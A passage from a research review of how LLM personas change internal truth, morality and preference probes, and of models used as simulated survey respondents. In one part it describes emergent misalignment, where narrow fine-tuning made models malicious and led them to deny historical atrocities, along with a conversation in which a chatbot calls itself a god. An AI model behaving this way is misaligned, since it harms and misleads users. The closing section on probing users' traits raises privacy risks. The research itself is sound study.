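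The study also provides evidence that the model represents the era's opinions separately from truth. A new probe, trained to tell era-believed from era-false statements, was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction (a cosine similarity of −0.003). This suggests that a model can represent the aether claim as typical of Darwin's time without representing it as true. However, the language model wrote the two sets of statements from different instructions, one asking for superseded theories and the other for claims such as fabricated history, so a classifier that saw only the text might separate them too.

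### Training a character into the model

Prompts leave a model's weights unchanged. Sturgeon and colleagues also compared three kinds of further training:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* trained the model on 300 questions with answers in the character's voice.
- *Open Character Training* started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The model learned to prefer answers that fit this description to its own ordinary answers, and then trained on reflections about itself in the character's voice.
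- *Emergent misalignment* is a side effect in which training on narrow harmful material, in this case mostly bad medical advice, makes a model malicious on unrelated topics. There was no historical character, and the false claims that moved most denied historical atrocities or praised the people who committed them.

The researchers also tested how firmly each model held to the false claims. They made the model assert a claim, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama.

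| Training | Shift towards "true" (0–1 scale) | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning produced convincing characters that gave up their false beliefs at the first challenge. They often stayed in character as they did so. A simulated Darwin, for example, could give up his belief in the aether and still sound like Darwin. The same models maintained true claims from the era 64.9% of the time.

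The shifts in the table aren't quite comparable. The figures for fine-tuning and emergent misalignment measure how far the false claims moved, while the figure for character training is the difference between era-believed and era-false statements in layer 30. In layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, that difference was 0.201, so the effect of character training may be closer to that of emergent misalignment than the table suggests. The misaligned models also kept defending false claims of every kind, including ordinary factual errors, so they may just have become less likely to retract anything they had said.

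These kinds of training can also rotate the truth direction. In layer 56, the cosine similarity between the original truth direction and a newly trained one averaged 0.82 after fine-tuning, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training. The result for character training depends heavily on the probe. A new probe separated era-believed from era-false statements by 0.201, while the original probe separated them by only 0.04. The separation was 0.39 when Sturgeon and colleagues kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 points for the trained model.

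These results suggest that fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, as the persona selection model implies, while emergent misalignment changes the model's view of the world. The model's behavior under challenge supports this better than the probe results alone. After fine-tuning, the probe scored statements believed in the character's era at 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. It therefore already scored superseded theories well above ordinary falsehoods before the model played anyone, perhaps because those theories sound plausible.

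### One sentence changes how concepts relate

The results look very different when the persona is political. *Persona Perspectives* measured how single-sentence prompts, such as "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", changed the relations among concepts in eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers built 33 *semantic axes*, such as good–bad, soft–hard and collective–individual. To make each axis, they took ten pairs of opposite words, subtracted the activations for one word in each pair from those for the other, and averaged the differences. They repeated this for each persona. The cosine similarity between two axes measures how closely the model associates the concepts. The table gives examples from Llama 3.1 8B.

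| Concepts | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Collective and good | 0.29 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Hard and good | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Hard and strong | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The first row is unsurprising because the prompt names the party. The other rows are more interesting because the prompt doesn't mention hardness or collective action. The personas also shifted individual words. Without a persona, how far a common word leaned towards "liberal" was almost uncorrelated with how far it leaned towards "good" (a correlation of 0.02 over 9,493 words). The correlation was 0.75 under the liberal persona and −0.79 under the conservative one.

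To see whether different models change in the same way, the researchers subtracted the similarity of each of the 528 pairs of axes under the conservative persona from its similarity under the liberal persona. These differences correlated at 0.84 on average between models. They also correlated at 0.64 on average with the differences between two simple word-vector models, one trained on liberal and one on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million tokens each.

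This is good evidence that the persona brings in associations from partisan writing and not just a preference for one party's name. The evidence would be stronger if the correlation excluded the liberal–conservative axis, because a few very large differences can raise a correlation considerably. That axis is part of 32 of the 528 pairs and changes by far the most.

The changed relations also help predict the effects of steering. The researchers steered the model along one axis, such as soft–hard, while it judged words on another, such as good–bad. The side effects under each persona correlated most strongly with that persona's own relations (0.59 for the liberal persona and 0.74 for the conservative) and least with the opposite persona's (0.44 and 0.57).

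### Truth and morality under a partisan persona

The same study trained truth probes on 9,192 uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia articles and morality probes on 8,000 descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as calling in sick honestly or dishonestly. It trained all the probes without a persona, then applied them without retraining under the two political personas.

The personas barely changed the probes' accuracy on ordinary material. Without a persona, three kinds of truth probe were 94–99% accurate on new statements, and the morality probes were about 99% accurate. The one exception was a truth probe based on eight features of a sparse autoencoder, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

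The probes' outputs changed with the persona on contested claims and actions. The truth test had 360 claims on 12 subjects, including climate change, the pandemic and election fraud. For claims that liberals usually endorse, the ordinary linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona, 98% under the liberal persona and well below 50% under the conservative one. For actions that conservatives usually approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe.

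The probes had the same weights throughout, so the model's activations for these claims must have changed. But many conservative claims still got low truth scores under the conservative persona, and the model seldom denied climate change in that role. In the smallest model, the linear truth probe's scores for conservative claims shifted in the wrong direction.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree partly because they tested different claims. The evidence against the aether is overwhelming, and the training text presumably presents it as a discarded theory. People still argue about election fraud and climate policy, so the model has learned conflicting accounts of them from current authors. The two studies broadly agree that a persona changes little on ordinary facts.

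However, high accuracy on ordinary statements doesn't prove that their scores moved less than those of contested ones. A probe's classification changes only when the score crosses zero. If a persona lowers every score by 2, a statement with a score of 4 goes from a 98% to an 88% probability of being true and is still classified as true. A statement with a score of 1 goes from 73% to 27% and is now classified as false. Contested claims may be reclassified so often partly because their scores start near zero. It would help to compare the shifts in score for both kinds of statement, not just accuracy for one and probabilities for the other.

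The studies also probe different tokens. Sturgeon and colleagues use the last token of the statement, before any marker that the model should reply. *Persona Perspectives* uses the last token of the whole prompt, where the model is preparing its answer, so a probe there could detect that the model is about to agree or disagree. The persona's effects were largest at this token. When the researchers averaged the activations over the prompt instead, the differences between axes kept nearly the same pattern but were about half as large.

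Sturgeon and colleagues partly checked this explanation by moving their statements from the user's turn to the model's own turn, and the results barely changed. Who makes the statement therefore doesn't seem to matter much, though it may still matter whether the model has to judge it.

A probe trained without a persona can't easily separate truth from the answer the model is about to give, because an ordinary assistant usually agrees with true statements and disagrees with false ones. Under a partisan persona, truth and the model's answer can differ. Without a persona, the models in *Persona Perspectives* already leaned liberal in both their answers and their probe readings, so the readings could reflect either what the model represents as true or the answer it is about to give.

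One test would keep the conservative persona but change the task, for instance by asking the model to state the opposite of the persona's view. A probe that tracks the coming answer should then reverse, while one that tracks what the persona holds true should not. It would also help to swap where the claims are read, with the partisan claims read at their last token and the claims about the aether read just before an answer.

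### When a conversation reverses the readings

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the reversal test. They trained a factuality probe for Google's Gemma 3 27B on yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They supplied both possible answers and measured the probe's output at the word "Yes" or "No".

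After the model was told that it was "opposite day" and shown two examples of false answers, the probe rated false answers to new questions as more factual than true ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Both probes seemed to have learned which answer was appropriate, which is usually the right one.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a better factuality probe on examples with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to rely on something that stayed the same in both. They tested it on two conversations produced by other models. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

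The new probe's readings for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the subject of the conversation, the readings reversed, and the answers that Lampinen and colleagues had labelled false now scored as more factual than the others. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero, but its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the probe readings switched back and forth with the speaker. They moved little after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model. Text about a strange idea was therefore not enough to produce the large changes, which came when the conversation presented the model as having taken a position itself. Lampinen and colleagues favor role-play over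 changed belief as an explanation, because a real change of mind would be unlikely to reverse with every turn of an argument.

The better probe makes it less likely that the readings only reflect an instruction about how to answer. But in the longer conversations the answers and the readings changed together, so it is still unclear whether the probe detected "true according to this character" or "what this character would answer". Lampinen and colleagues also took the readings after the answer had appeared, so they could not easily test whether these representations had caused it.

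A long conversation may affect a model more than a persona prompt does, because the earlier replies are in the model's own voice. This could help explain why the chakra claims reversed while the aether claims hardly moved. Small model size doesn't seem to cause the effect, at least within the Gemma 3 family, where it was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model than in the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion one showed little change. Steering along the same direction could also make a model more factual at the start of a conversation and less factual later.

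### Can personas share a preference direction?

Personas differ in their preferences as well as in what they accept as true. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a story. From many of these choices they calculated a *utility* for each task, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers it. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of each task description, with the model only in its default Assistant role.

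On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the Assistant's utilities at 0.867 in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers then applied the same probe to Gemma under six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross.

Kross is the best test because his preferences correlate slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.146). If the probe had only learned what the Assistant likes, its predictions for Kross should also have correlated negatively with his utilities. Instead, the correlation was 0.243, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in his preferences, but the change of sign is hard to explain unless the two personas share part of a representation. In all 42 combinations of a training persona and a different test persona, the probe did better than the similarity of the two personas' preferences would predict.

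But for pairs that excluded the Assistant, a probe's predictions still correlated more strongly with the preferences of the persona in its training data (0.67 on average) than with those of the persona the model was playing (0.43). If a researcher trained a probe on the mathematician and applied it to the slacker, its predictions would probably be closer to the mathematician's preferences than to the slacker's.

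Steering gave stronger results in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues added the Assistant's preference direction at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. Across the six personas, this raised the probability of choosing the first task from about 5% at one extreme of steering to about 95% at the other. Steering could make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so the direction doesn't just strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. In open conversation, the same steering made Kross more cruel but didn't make the Assistant cruel. The direction seems to represent something like "good by this character's standards".

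The preference probe also responded to truth. Without a persona, it scored true statements higher than false ones (effect size 1.9). When the prompt described the model as a compulsive liar, the order reversed, with almost equal separation (effect size −1.84). A direction fitted to preferences between tasks can therefore look like a truth direction, and a truth probe might also pick up some of the model's preferences.

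The evidence that personas share a preference representation is weaker outside Gemma. The steering method had no comparable effect on Qwen 3.5 122B. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into that model's weights, the Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 on the sadist, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 on the Assistant. Characters trained into the small Llama 3.1 8B did share some of the Assistant's preference direction, so training a persona into the weights doesn't always give it separate representations. A conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the representation "largely shared across personas". The full paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits these results better.

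### A uniform shift or a rearrangement

It is tempting to imagine a persona as a single vector v that the model adds to its activations whatever the subject. If that were the whole story, a truth probe with weights w would give a statement with activations x the reading

w·(x + v) = w·x + w·v

Every statement's reading would shift by the same amount, w·v, so no claim could gain on another. The semantic axes wouldn't change at all, because each is a difference between two words and the added vector cancels out:

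(a + v) − (b + v) = a − b

The experiments rule this out. The claims that Darwin believed gained on matched claims that he would have rejected. Under the conservative persona, liberal claims lost ground to conservative ones. The axes changed their relations to one another in all eight models. So a persona must also make a change that depends on the subject:

activations with the persona = x + v + c(x)

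c(x) is the part of the change that differs from one word or statement to the next. A probe that only has to tell Elizabeth Warren from Ted Cruz can succeed by detecting v, even if c(x) were zero and the model connected guns, freedom and safety in the same way for both senators. These connections are arguably closer to what people mean by an outlook, and a single reading along a fixed direction can't describe them.

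Robbani's survey probes could have worked only if the activations already combined the group with the question. The results for partisan personas suggest that activations sometimes combine a persona with the subject. No one seems to have checked whether the liberal–conservative direction found from lawmakers' names relates to other concepts in the same way when the model adopts a partisan role.

A fixed direction can still capture part of what personas have in common, especially if its training data are varied. Gilg and colleagues trained preference probes on 2,000 tasks in total, drawn from one to four personas, and tested them on other personas. The average correlation rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. A comparable probe for truth or morality would need training data from several personas that include both contested claims and facts on which they all agree. The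 researcher would also have to decide in advance whether to label contested claims by what is true or by what the persona would accept, since a single probe can't measure both when they differ.

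## Judging how well a model understands different viewpoints

A researcher who labels claims by what a persona would accept needs evidence of that persona's views. Darwin's views are recorded in his letters and books. Members of a living group, such as American atheists, are the authority on what they believe, and researchers can compare a model with them in several ways.

Suppose a model has to speak as an American atheist about prayer in public schools. Researchers could test whether the model correctly estimates the share of atheists who oppose such prayer, or whether 100 simulated atheists disagree with each other about as much as 100 real ones. They could ask atheists whether they accept the model's reasons as their own. They could also pose a question that atheists have rarely discussed, such as whether a hospital's chatbot should offer to pray with patients, and check whether the model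 still answers as atheists do.

Someone can be able to predict a group's answers without being able to argue for its views, or the reverse. A pollster with a good table of results can predict atheists' answers without being able to argue for any of them, while an atheist columnist can argue well and still badly misjudge how many atheists agree.

### Predicting a group's answers

The idea of using models as survey respondents goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the backgrounds of real survey participants and called the results silicon samples. They proposed four conditions for a good sample: readers can't tell its text from human text, the text reveals the background given in the prompt, the text follows naturally from that background, and the relations among attitudes, background and behavior match those in human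 data.

In one test, judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human-written lists of words about the US parties and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists. GPT-3 therefore did well on the first condition, but text can pass as human without representing any particular group well.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* compared nine models directly with the groups in its poll data. It scored the agreement between two sets of answers as

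1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance and N the number of options. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options and the model always picks the second, W is 1 and the agreement is 0.67. If the model always picks the last option, W is 3 and the agreement is 0.

On most topics, the models agreed with the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. The researchers then told the models to answer as members of a particular group, which they stated in an answer to an earlier survey question, in a short self-description, or in an instruction to pretend. Most models' answers moved modestly closer to the group's. People over 65, Mormons and widowed people remained poorly represented.

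Some newer models do much better on differences between groups. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), people rated news headlines as more accurate when the headlines matched their politics. When GPT 5.2 stood in for the participants, it showed a partisan gap 0.86 times the size of the human one. Gemma's gap was 0.36 times the human one, and Llama showed none. This is a stricter test than average accuracy, because a model that ignored the participants' politics would show no gap.

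*Demographic Prompting at Scale* reports that adding demographic attributes to the prompt can lower a model's agreement with people, and that DeepSeek did best on every task when the prompt contained none.

A probe could help explain a result like Llama's. If a probe can use Llama's activations to predict how much Democrats and Republicans differ on a headline, and does so more accurately than is possible from the headline's wording alone, then Llama has information that doesn't show in its ratings. If the probe fails, Llama may lack the information, or it may store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

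### Reproducing disagreement within a group

Chat models are bad at producing varied answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls.

They then had GPT-4o answer each of 100 Pew questions as 100 personas with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. They repeated some pairs of persona and question 50 times, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of these pairs. The total variation distance between the personas' pooled answers and the poll averaged 0.46, so on average 46% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real ones. Giving the personas the backgrounds of the poll's respondents didn't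 help (0.48).

When Jang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to estimate how the public's answers were split, its error fell to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where these estimates were worst, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the distribution but can't sample from it.

The main evidence on opinions concerns the American public as a whole. The request for an estimate didn't mention any group, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o knows how atheists differ from Baptists. The model may also be partly recalling published polls. A researcher could test this by asking separately how each group splits on unpublished questions.

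Asking the model about a group also takes much less work than probing it. If the model describes the group accurately, the researcher knows it has the information, and a probe can only help find where that information gets lost. A probe is more useful when the description and the simulated answers are both wrong.

It is not entirely clear why the answers collapse. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that next-token training rewards the likelier answer and so erases differences within groups. As a description of the training objective, this is doubtful. If 70% of the relevant texts say yes and the model gives "yes" a probability p, its average loss is

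−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This is 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 1.39 at p = 0.99, so the objective favors the real split.

Jang and colleagues' results point to later training instead. They asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to sample from stated distributions, such as a fair coin. The base versions had average errors of 0.19 to 0.20, and the chat versions had 0.34 to 0.54. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every training stage, the error rose at each stage after the base model, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further training on ordinary text did not cause a similar rise in another model. However, these tests didn't involve opinions, and the base models weren't reliable either.

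Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a Berkeley dissertation, concludes that researchers should simulate people by giving base models life stories instead of instructing chat models to play roles. Kang gives a base model an open-ended prompt, such as "Tell me about yourself", and collects thousands of first-person stories. Kang then estimates each narrator's likely background and matches the stories to real survey participants. If a story has a 0.8 probability of coming from a woman and a 0.5 probability of coming from someone over 65, its match with a woman over 65 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Kang gives the model the best-matching story before the survey questions.

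Kang reports that this method brings the answers closer to Pew's results than earlier persona methods do, including for under-represented groups. Longer and more consistent stories also helped reproduce the mistaken beliefs that Democrats and Republicans hold about each other. The approach is promising, but it changes several things at once, including the type of model, the amount of detail and the form of the prompt. Most studies of adopted personas use short instructions, so their probes may have tested models under poor conditions.

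Chat models can also improve without new training. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, which lowered the error on Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36. Almost any added variety would reduce the error, because the model's answers were so uniform. The model's gaps between Democrats and Republicans also became more realistic, which is stronger evidence of improvement. Their correlation with the real gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and they had the right direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%.

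*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar improvement that is harder to interpret. The method generates several perspectives for each demographic group in a country and averages the predicted answers. Across 131 countries, this reduced the error by 8% to 26% compared with an earlier method. But weighting the groups by their estimated share of the population worked slightly worse than weighting them equally, and giving the smallest groups the most weight worked about as well as equal weights. Wu and colleagues point out that the larger groups had larger errors. The result also suggests that much of the gain came from averaging many perspectives rather than from matching views to the right groups.

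### Reasons that members accept as their own

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the *ideological Turing test*, based on the idea that someone who can pass as a supporter of the other side probably understands that side well. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which partisans wrote as members of the opposing party, and readers from both parties tried to spot the impostors. Writers from both parties passed. *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* (Petrova, 2026) reports on another study in which people generally described opposing views quite well. A model that passes may therefore do no better than an ordinary person.

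Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets the goal that Claude should pass the ideological Turing test by describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. Its evaluation instead uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging whether the two replies in each pair are equally helpful. The two Claude models tested scored 94% and 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Llama 4 66%. However, a model could get a perfect score by describing both sides equally badly. There seems to be no large ideological Turing test of a current model with members of each side as judges.

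Wang and colleagues came closer by collecting two kinds of human text from 3,200 participants. Members of 16 groups answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as if they belonged to those groups. The researchers then had four models from 2023 answer as members of each group and checked which kind of human text the models' replies resembled more.

On questions about what it is like to belong to the group, each identity had 24 comparisons, covering six measures for each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On questions about topics such as immigration, the pattern held for the first two groups but was much weaker for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired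 vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border.

Wang and colleagues suggest that when a text explicitly mentions an identity, the writer is often an outsider. As a partial remedy, they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, which often brought the replies closer to what members of the group wrote. Their measures compare the wording and content of texts, so they don't show whether members would have rejected the replies.

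Asking a group's members is the direct way to find out whether a model understands their viewpoint, but members can disagree. For *TALES* (2025), 9 people in focus groups and 15 in individual surveys marked passages in model-written stories that misrepresented their culture. *TALES* notes that one participant may object to a detail that another accepts. A test therefore needs enough judges to show how widely members share an objection.

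How well the judges know the person or group also matters. For *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a system to imitate one of themselves from ten years of private messages. The person's friends and colleagues chatted with two hidden participants and tried to pick the real one. They chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed against a friend imitating the same person, they chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and with only 10 rounds, the true rate in the second comparison could be from about 40% to 89%. *Who are you?* also cites a test in which current methods failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Similarly, if a model's portrait of a Hindu convinces Baptists, that is weak evidence that the model understands Hindus.

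A probe can't replace the judgment of people from the group being portrayed. Suppose one model represents blind people through what blind people have written, and another through what sighted people imagine. A probe for "blind" could be equally accurate in both, so its accuracy can't show whether a portrayal is fair, whether it reflects knowledge or stereotype, or whether members of the group would recognise themselves in it. A probe can help explain why a model failed. If members reject the model's essay but a probe on its activations correctly predicts which arguments they would accept, the model may need a better prompt rather than more information about the group.

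### Carrying a viewpoint to a new question

Familiar questions can make a model look better than it is, because it may have seen the answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) avoided this by running 19 new studies with people who had already answered over 500 questions. For each person, they gave a model all the earlier answers and asked it to predict the new ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, they scored a prediction of 6 for an answer of 5 as 0.833 accurate, because it missed by one sixth of the scale's range.

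| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A prompt that was the same for everybody (third row) achieved 88% of the improvement over random answers, so an accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds. The 500 answers added almost nothing to the accuracy from demographics alone, although they did improve the correlation.

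The correlation measures how well the model predicts which people will give higher answers to a given question. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier study reported much higher correlations because it compared answers across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting the same generally popular answers for everyone. Robbani's map of groups in Mistral had a similar weakness.

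A probe could show where the personal information stops being useful. If the activations before a new answer still predict how the person differs from others, the model has applied the viewpoint to the new question but failed to express it. If they predict only what most people say, the model probably hasn't applied the viewpoint at all.

### A test protocol for persona probes

It helps to look for obvious mistakes in the model's answers before training a probe. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) proposes three checks that require few resources. They test whether an "average" opinion lies between the opinions of the groups that make it up, whether answers stay fairly stable when the developer updates the model, and whether groups differ where there is good reason to expect it.

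They tried this by having models adopt male and female personas and rate how harmful a claim would be to certain groups. On claims about abortion, the male and female personas' ratings differed by 2.09 points in GPT-3.5's June 2023 version and 1.09 in its November version. The difference was only 0.07 for GPT-4 and about one point in a small sample of real people. None of the tested models passed all three checks, but they all date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may do better.

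If the answers look reasonable, or if the aim is to find out why they don't, the following tests build on each other:

| Test | Procedure | Result that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect cues | Train the probe on stated identities and test it on life stories that only suggest them | It does no better than chance on the stories |
| Beyond the prompt's words | Compare it with a classifier that sees only the text, and with a prompt that names the person but asks for no persona | The text classifier or the other prompt does just as well |
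| Real answers | Predict a group's answers to new poll questions | It does no better than predicting the average training answer every time |
| Group-blind baseline | Compare it with a prediction that ignores which group the question is about | The baseline is at least as accurate |
| Single questions | Rank the groups on each question separately | The ranking is unrelated to the real one |
| Effect on the output | Replace one group's activations with another's | The answers move no closer to the new group's than after a random change |
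| New conditions | Test new topics and templates, then repeat the procedure on other models | The result holds only for the original material |

The order matters because an earlier failure changes how later results should be interpreted. For example, if a text classifier predicts identity as well as the probe does, an effect on the output may come only from the word "atheist". A probe can also agree fairly well with real answers while predicting the same split for every group, as the example of groups A and B showed.

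If a probe passes every earlier test but the researcher's intervention doesn't change the output, the probe has still found information about how groups differ. The model just doesn't use that information where the researcher intervened.

Election studies show how to build a baseline that leaves out group information. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, used language models to reconstruct the 2021 Czech election from the profiles of 3,880 survey participants. They also asked the models to answer as an unspecified Czech resident, which measures what a model predicts without a voter's profile. Separately, they asked the models directly for the result, to measure what they may remember about the election.

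Ranking groups on single questions takes a lot of data. With 130 respondents per group and opinion split roughly evenly, a difference of less than about 12 percentage points between two groups could be due to chance. A random ranking of three groups is also correct one time in six. A study therefore needs large groups, or many questions on which the groups clearly differ.

Researchers should choose the new topics before they see any results. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) fixed its first 45 test questions before running the models, and a separate model that had not seen the results wrote 45 more. Activations have different meanings in a different family of models, so the researcher has to train a new probe there and check whether it passes the same tests.

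No published probe seems to have gone through the whole sequence. The name-reversal control casts doubt on how much the senator probes detect beyond a familiar name, and Robbani's survey probes performed worse than the group-blind baseline.

### Which models the evidence covers

Probing requires access to activations, so nearly all the evidence comes from models whose developers publish the weights. Many of the central results come from Llama, Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Researchers have also probed larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B for truth and Qwen 3.5 122B for preferences. Anthropic has used its access to study emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But no one seems to have published a probe for the politics or religion of an adopted persona in any leading closed model.

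A model's size probably affects how well it understands different viewpoints. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave seven open models up to 200,000 invented personas and had them respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis. With ordinary persona descriptions, the answers covered 14–35% of the test's ideological space for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and up to 49% for models with at least 70 billion.

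The smaller models also responded less reliably to explicit political cues. When Bernardelle and colleagues added left-libertarian cues to the personas, three of the four smallest models moved in the wrong direction on economics, while all the largest ones moved as intended. Robbani ran the patching tests only on a 7-billion-parameter model, so a larger one might make more use of group identity. But a wider range of answers isn't necessarily more accurate. The personas were invented, so there were no real people's answers to compare with the models', and a large model could be producing more extreme stereotypes.

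The evidence from outputs covers more powerful models, but it is uneven. GPT 5.2 reproduced most of the partisan gap in one experiment on headlines, while the findings on outsiders' imitations come from 2023 models. Researchers would have to repeat those tests before applying the results to current systems.

### Inferring the traits of real people

A probe that can detect a persona's religion might also detect a user's. A company could then sort its users by religion, race or politics without asking them. A chatbot can also guess such traits in words, but a probe can do it for every message without leaving any sign in the conversation.

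So far, such probes work much less well on real people than on invented ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained linear probes for traits such as age, ethnicity and religion on real people's conversations with chatbots. In some of the later layers of Gemma and Llama, the probes nearly always beat guessing but still performed poorly. By contrast, the dashboard's probes reached up to 98% accuracy on conversations that models had written to display a trait.

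A probe may also detect a writing style rather than a trait of the writer. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), one probe on Llama-3.2-3B was 98.8% accurate at telling whether a message used language associated with women or with men, but another was only 71.7% accurate at telling the gender of the name at the end. A company that used the first probe to infer gender would misclassify people who don't write in the way associated with their gender.

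When a trait is rare, even a good probe is wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users belong to a religious minority, and a probe correctly classifies 90% of members and 90% of everyone else. It flags 18 members and 98 other people, so 84% of those it flags don't belong to the minority. The 18 members may be worse off than the people flagged by mistake, particularly where membership is dangerous.

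Better accuracy therefore doesn't remove the risk. Research on adopted personas can at least avoid collecting private data, because voting records, published polls and invented life stories can supply the labels. But the trained probe might still work on users. Before releasing a probe, researchers could run the test that varies the user's trait and the persona's trait separately, to check whether it responds only to the adopted persona. If so, it would be of little use for profiling users.
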